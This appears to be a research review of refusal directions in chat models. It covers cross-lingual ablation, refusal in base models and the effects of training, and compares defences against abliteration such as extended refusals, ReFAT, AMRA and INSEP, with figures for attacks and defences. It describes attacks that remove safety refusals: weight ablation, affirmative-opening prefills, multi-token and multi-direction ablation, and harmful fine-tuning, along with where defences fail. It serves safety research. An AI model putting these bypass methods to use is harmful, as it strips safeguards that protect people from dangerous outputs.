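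Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

For the English direction on Belarusian, with the rates truncated to two decimals, this gives (0.99 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24) = 0.75/0.76 ≈ 0.99, so ablation removed nearly all the remaining refusal. The same calculation for the English direction gives 0.81 on Bashkir and 0.89 on Tajik.

The Tajik direction had an effect of 0.00 on Tajik itself, and the Bashkir direction had an effect of −1.30 on Bashkir. The Bashkir figure looks large because compliance could have risen by at most 12 percentage points, and it fell by 16. Ivanova concluded that neither direction reliably controls refusal in any of the four languages. This is too strong for the Tajik direction, which raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English.

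The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer used for ablation but resembled it more in later layers, so the choice of layer may be part of why it failed. The study covers one model and four source languages. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three added languages, checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir.

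A simpler explanation is that the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts can capture refusal only if the model refuses enough of the harmful ones. Qwen refused just 12% of them in Bashkir and 8% in Tajik. Ablating the English direction removed most of these refusals, which suggests that they depend on much the same direction as refusals in English. If so, the direction would be hard to estimate from Bashkir and Tajik prompts but would still affect refusal in both languages. Adding the English direction also made the model refuse more in both, though compliance fell only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, compared with 1% in Belarusian.

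## Where the direction comes from, and training models to withstand its removal

Base models have been through pretraining but not chat or safety training. Like chat models prompted in Bashkir or Tajik, they may refuse too rarely for the difference-in-means method to capture refusal. Arditi and colleagues assumed that base models do not refuse harmful requests at all. But in an appendix, they compared the refusal directions of four chat models with activations in the corresponding base models. As in the chat models, the activations aligned strongly with these directions on harmful prompts and much less on harmless ones. Pretraining therefore already produces a response to harmful prompts along the same direction, though the comparison does not show whether this response affects what a base model writes.

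### Refusal in base models

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues tested whether models refuse harmful requests before chat training. They gave three base models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and counted replies that opened with stock refusal phrases. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Adding a refusal direction from either the base model or the chat model raised the base models' refusal rates above 88%. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablation removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training in these two models mostly strengthens a mechanism that pretraining already produced.

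Meta's LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but often with a short, blunt statement. Adding its own direction often made it say that it did not understand the request or could not do what the user asked. Ablating that direction did not stop it from refusing. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model made from LLaMA 1, ablation worked with Vicuna's own direction but not with LLaMA 1's. Chat training seems to have changed the refusal mechanism more here, although LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes repeated the instruction instead of answering.

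Of the three, only LLaMA 1 has pretraining data from before ChatGPT. Gemma and Qwen may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations in their pretraining data, so their refusals could partly come from another model's safety training. Qwen's developers report using earlier Qwen models to write pretraining text for Qwen 2, and they may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. But chatbot text cannot explain every refusal by a base model. Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data also predate ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests in a similar dialogue format. People also turn down requests on the internet, and a model that predicts text will sometimes predict that an assistant does the same.

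Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ablated the base model's refusal direction in the chat model. Refusal of harmful requests fell only from 98% to 95% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 98% to 87% in Gemma 2 9B. Ablating the chat model's own direction reduced it to 1% or less in both. They concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction. This conclusion fits Qwen 1.5 0.5B less well, because ablating the base model's direction cut its refusals from 85% to 13%.

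In Gemma, the chat model's direction works in the base model, but the base model's direction hardly works in the chat model. Poor estimates from base models could explain this asymmetry. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused only 21% of harmful requests, and ablating its own direction lowered that to 17%. A direction that hardly reduces refusal in its own model is unlikely to do so in another, regardless of what pretraining contributed. Du and colleagues do not report the same check for Gemma.

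*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) followed one small model, OLMo-2 1B, through its published training stages. The base model refused few of 60 harmful requests, and ablating the refusal direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, it refused nearly all of the requests, and ablation removed some of these refusals. Ablation removed considerably more after the later stages, although the direction hardly changed.

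These results seem to conflict with those of Kissane and colleagues, but the two studies obtained their directions differently. Labunets estimated a direction from each stage's own activations, whereas Kissane and colleagues also transferred the chat model's direction into the base model. The OLMo-2 base model might have responded to a transferred direction, even though its own activations yielded no effective one. The OLMo-2 base model also rarely refused, so ablation had few refusals to remove.

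The training method also affects the direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse in three ways: by imitating example answers, by imitating answers that begin with reasoning about safety, and by preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods, and training with reasoning produced the most distinctive one. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, training with reasoning also made the difference between harmful and harmless activations grow gradually across the layers, whereas the other methods produced a peak. However, preference optimisation used a different set of prompts, which may explain some of the differences. Nguyen and colleagues tested the directions by steering rather than ablation,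 so it is unclear whether a more gradual signal is harder to remove.

### Repeated openings and stable rank

Labunets proposes that refusal concentrates in a few directions because the refusals in training data tend to open with the same words. During fine-tuning, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training makes the token in the example more likely. For the first token of a refusal, the gradient at the final activation is

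gᵢ = W pᵢ − w_r

where w_r is the vector the model uses to score the opening token *r*, and W pᵢ is the average of all such vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model assigned on example *i*. Training pushes the activation against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If every refusal opens with "I", w_r is the same for every example and the pushes are similar. If the openings vary, the pushes vary too. This is an approximation, because training changes the weights and moves the activations only indirectly.

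To measure the variety, Labunets uses stable rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors effectively spreads over. It is the sum of the squared singular values of a matrix divided by the largest of them, where the singular values measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular axes. For the openings, each refusal becomes a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else. The squared singular values are then just the number of times each opening occurs. With N refusals,

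stable rank = N / (count of the most common opening) = 1 / (share of the most common opening)

If all 80 refusals in a set have the same opening, that opening's share is 1 and the stable rank is 1. If eight openings occur ten times each, the largest share is 1/8 and the stable rank is 8. The stable rank is close to the number of openings only when they are about equally common. If one of the eight occurs 45 times and the others five times each, the stable rank is only 80/45, or about 1.8.

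The variety of openings might not carry over to the middle layers, where the most effective refusal directions are found, so Labunets measured how training steps change the activations there in OLMo-2 1B. One small step on the opening of a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction, while a step on a compliant answer or random English words moved them the other way. The changes produced by refusals had stable ranks of about 1 to 3 across 60 prompts, close to those of the differences between harmful and harmless activations. But the main axis of change only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 in the middle layer that Labunets used for ablation.

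Labunets then fine-tuned the chat version of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 equally common openings, and compared the models at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank of the activations was higher and ablating one direction removed fewer refusals. In the two runs that Labunets followed throughout training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

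This result comes from one small model that had already learned to refuse. The effect of ablation also faded in both runs as training continued, so the number of openings is not the only factor. Labunets did not test removing several directions at once, which might still work if varied openings only spread refusal over more directions.

### Training on longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, also changed the form of refusals, but did so to defend models against abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove the refusal direction. They fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with extended refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and the ethical reasons for refusing. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers to keep the models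 useful.

The table compares the original models with the versions trained on extended refusals. Coherence is the share of responses that are well-formed, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Refusals in training | Refusal before ablation | Refusal after | Coherence after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Ordinary | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
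| Llama-2 7B | Extended | 100.0 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Ordinary | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Extended | 100.0 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Ordinary | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Extended | 100.0 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

Ablation lowered the refusal rates of the original models by 78 to 80 percentage points, but those of the models trained on extended refusals by less than 10. Before ablation, this training had lowered MMLU scores only slightly. After ablation, scores fell by about five points in Llama-2 7B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and the Qwen model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. A defender might not mind this, since someone who removes the refusal direction gets a less useful model.

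Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that training on extended refusals disperses the refusal signal over many dimensions. They found that ablation reduced the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations less in the models trained this way than in the original models. Dispersal would produce this result, but the result shows only that the ablated direction accounted for less of the distance. Extended refusals also open with a description of the topic, so their first words vary far more than those of refusals that begin with "I cannot". The result therefore fits Labunets's account, though the length and content of the refusals also changed.

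The refusal rates may also overstate the protection. Another language model classified responses as safe or unsafe, so a harmless overview or an incoherent response could count as a refusal. About 11% of Llama-2's responses after ablation were incoherent.

### Hiding the direction from the estimate

Other defences act on the direction itself. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2024) proposed ReFAT, which ablates the refusal direction during training so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. They re-estimated the direction every four training steps because it can shift as the model learns. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) tried to make the direction harder to find with AMRA, a method that replaces the activations that induce refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later components to compensate.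 Truong reports that AMRA improved refusal after abliteration by 2.16 points in Llama 3 8B and by 14.70 points in Gemma 2 9B, but that it reduced Gemma's usefulness more than Llama's.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that defences such as ReFAT leave harmful and harmless activations easy to separate, so an attacker can simply estimate a new direction. They train the model to make the two groups overlap along the difference-in-means direction. If *p* is an activation's component along that direction, the separation they reduce is

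d = (mean of *p* on harmful prompts − mean of *p* on harmless prompts)² / (sum of the two variances of *p*)

Suppose the means are 10 and 0 and each variance is 2. The separation *d* is then 100/4 = 25. If training moves the means to 1 and 0 without changing the variances, *d* falls to 1/4. The model cannot lower *d* just by shrinking its activations. Halving them all would reduce the squared gap to 25 and the sum of the variances to 1, so *d* would still be 25.

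A model could also achieve overlap by no longer distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. To prevent this, Brugere and colleagues train it to reproduce its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. They add refusals that follow an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is", because attackers can bypass refusal by writing the first words of the reply. At each step, they re-estimate the direction and train on the prompts that are easiest to separate.

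In Llama 3.2 1B, the difference-in-means direction ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% afterward, which is about chance. But another direction, which accounts for how the activations vary, still separated the groups almost perfectly. Removing that direction from the defended model produced almost no harmful answers, with an average harm score of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model therefore still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but its refusals do not depend on either direction. This shows that a model can refuse without relying on its difference-in-means direction, and that ordinary chat models rely on it because of how developers trained them.

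### Comparing the defences

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight chat models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. ReFAT, AMRA and ART (abliteration-resistant tuning) were designed to resist abliteration. Representation rerouting, latent adversarial training and Booster protect safety training more generally. Four of the five attacks removed one or more directions from the weights, and the fifth started the model's reply with an affirmative opening.

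On Qwen 2.5 7B, the harm score after difference-in-means ablation was 0.052 with INSEP and 0.801 without a defence. But a low harm score can come from a damaged model, as in Arditi's "turtle" example, or from one that refuses everything. Latent adversarial training reduced average harm to 0.003 in Llama 3.2 1B, but the model then refused 86% of benign requests. Brugere and colleagues therefore ranked the defences by a composite score:

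composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Directness is the share of responses that address the question. The composite uses the lowest of the three behavioural measures, so a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. For INSEP on Qwen 2.5 7B, average harm was 0.075, the lowest behavioural measure was 0.936 and MMLU did not fall, so the composite is 0.925 × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.87. Latent adversarial training had a composite of only 0.087 on Llama 3.2 1B, even though its harm was near zero.

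The table gives averages over the eight models, except that AMRA has results for only seven. The last column uses the most harmful attack on each model instead of the average over attacks.

| Defence | Harm | Composite | Composite under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
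| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP had the highest average composite score on every model. ReFAT and AMRA scored below the undefended models, ReFAT because it allowed more harm on average and AMRA because it often made responses incoherent or evasive. Settings explain part of the gap between INSEP and the earlier defences. When Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings on Qwen 2.5 7B, the best score for representation rerouting rose from 0.459 to 0.763, but the best for ReFAT was only 0.398.

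INSEP also had an advantage in the comparison because its training included affirmative openings, which were one of the attacks tested. Without that attack, it still averaged 0.789, against 0.540 for ART, the next best defence. The attacks that remove directions mostly estimated them from prompts similar to INSEP's training data, which could also have helped it. But in a test on Llama 3.2 1B with prompts from a separate collection, harm after ablation was 0.033 with INSEP and 0.489 without a defence.

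INSEP reduces the separation at the final token of the prompt, and it was weaker against attackers who also considered earlier tokens. When they could choose among the last five tokens in Llama 3.2 1B, the worst harm score was 0.328, compared with 0.795 without a defence. Extending the training to all five tokens lowered it to 0.133. Piras and colleagues' approach of removing several local directions was the most harmful attack on INSEP in four of the eight models, but its average harm was only 0.113.

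Brugere and colleagues did not compare INSEP with extended refusals, so there is no direct evidence of which works better. They left harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains the model on harmful answers, out of the main comparison. In a small test on Llama 3.2 1B, it produced a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without a defence, so INSEP offered essentially no protection. They also did not test an attack that uses optimisation to find a new direction in the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on undefended ones. Such a search does not rely on the difference between average activations that INSEP suppresses, and it might find whatever the model now uses to refuse.
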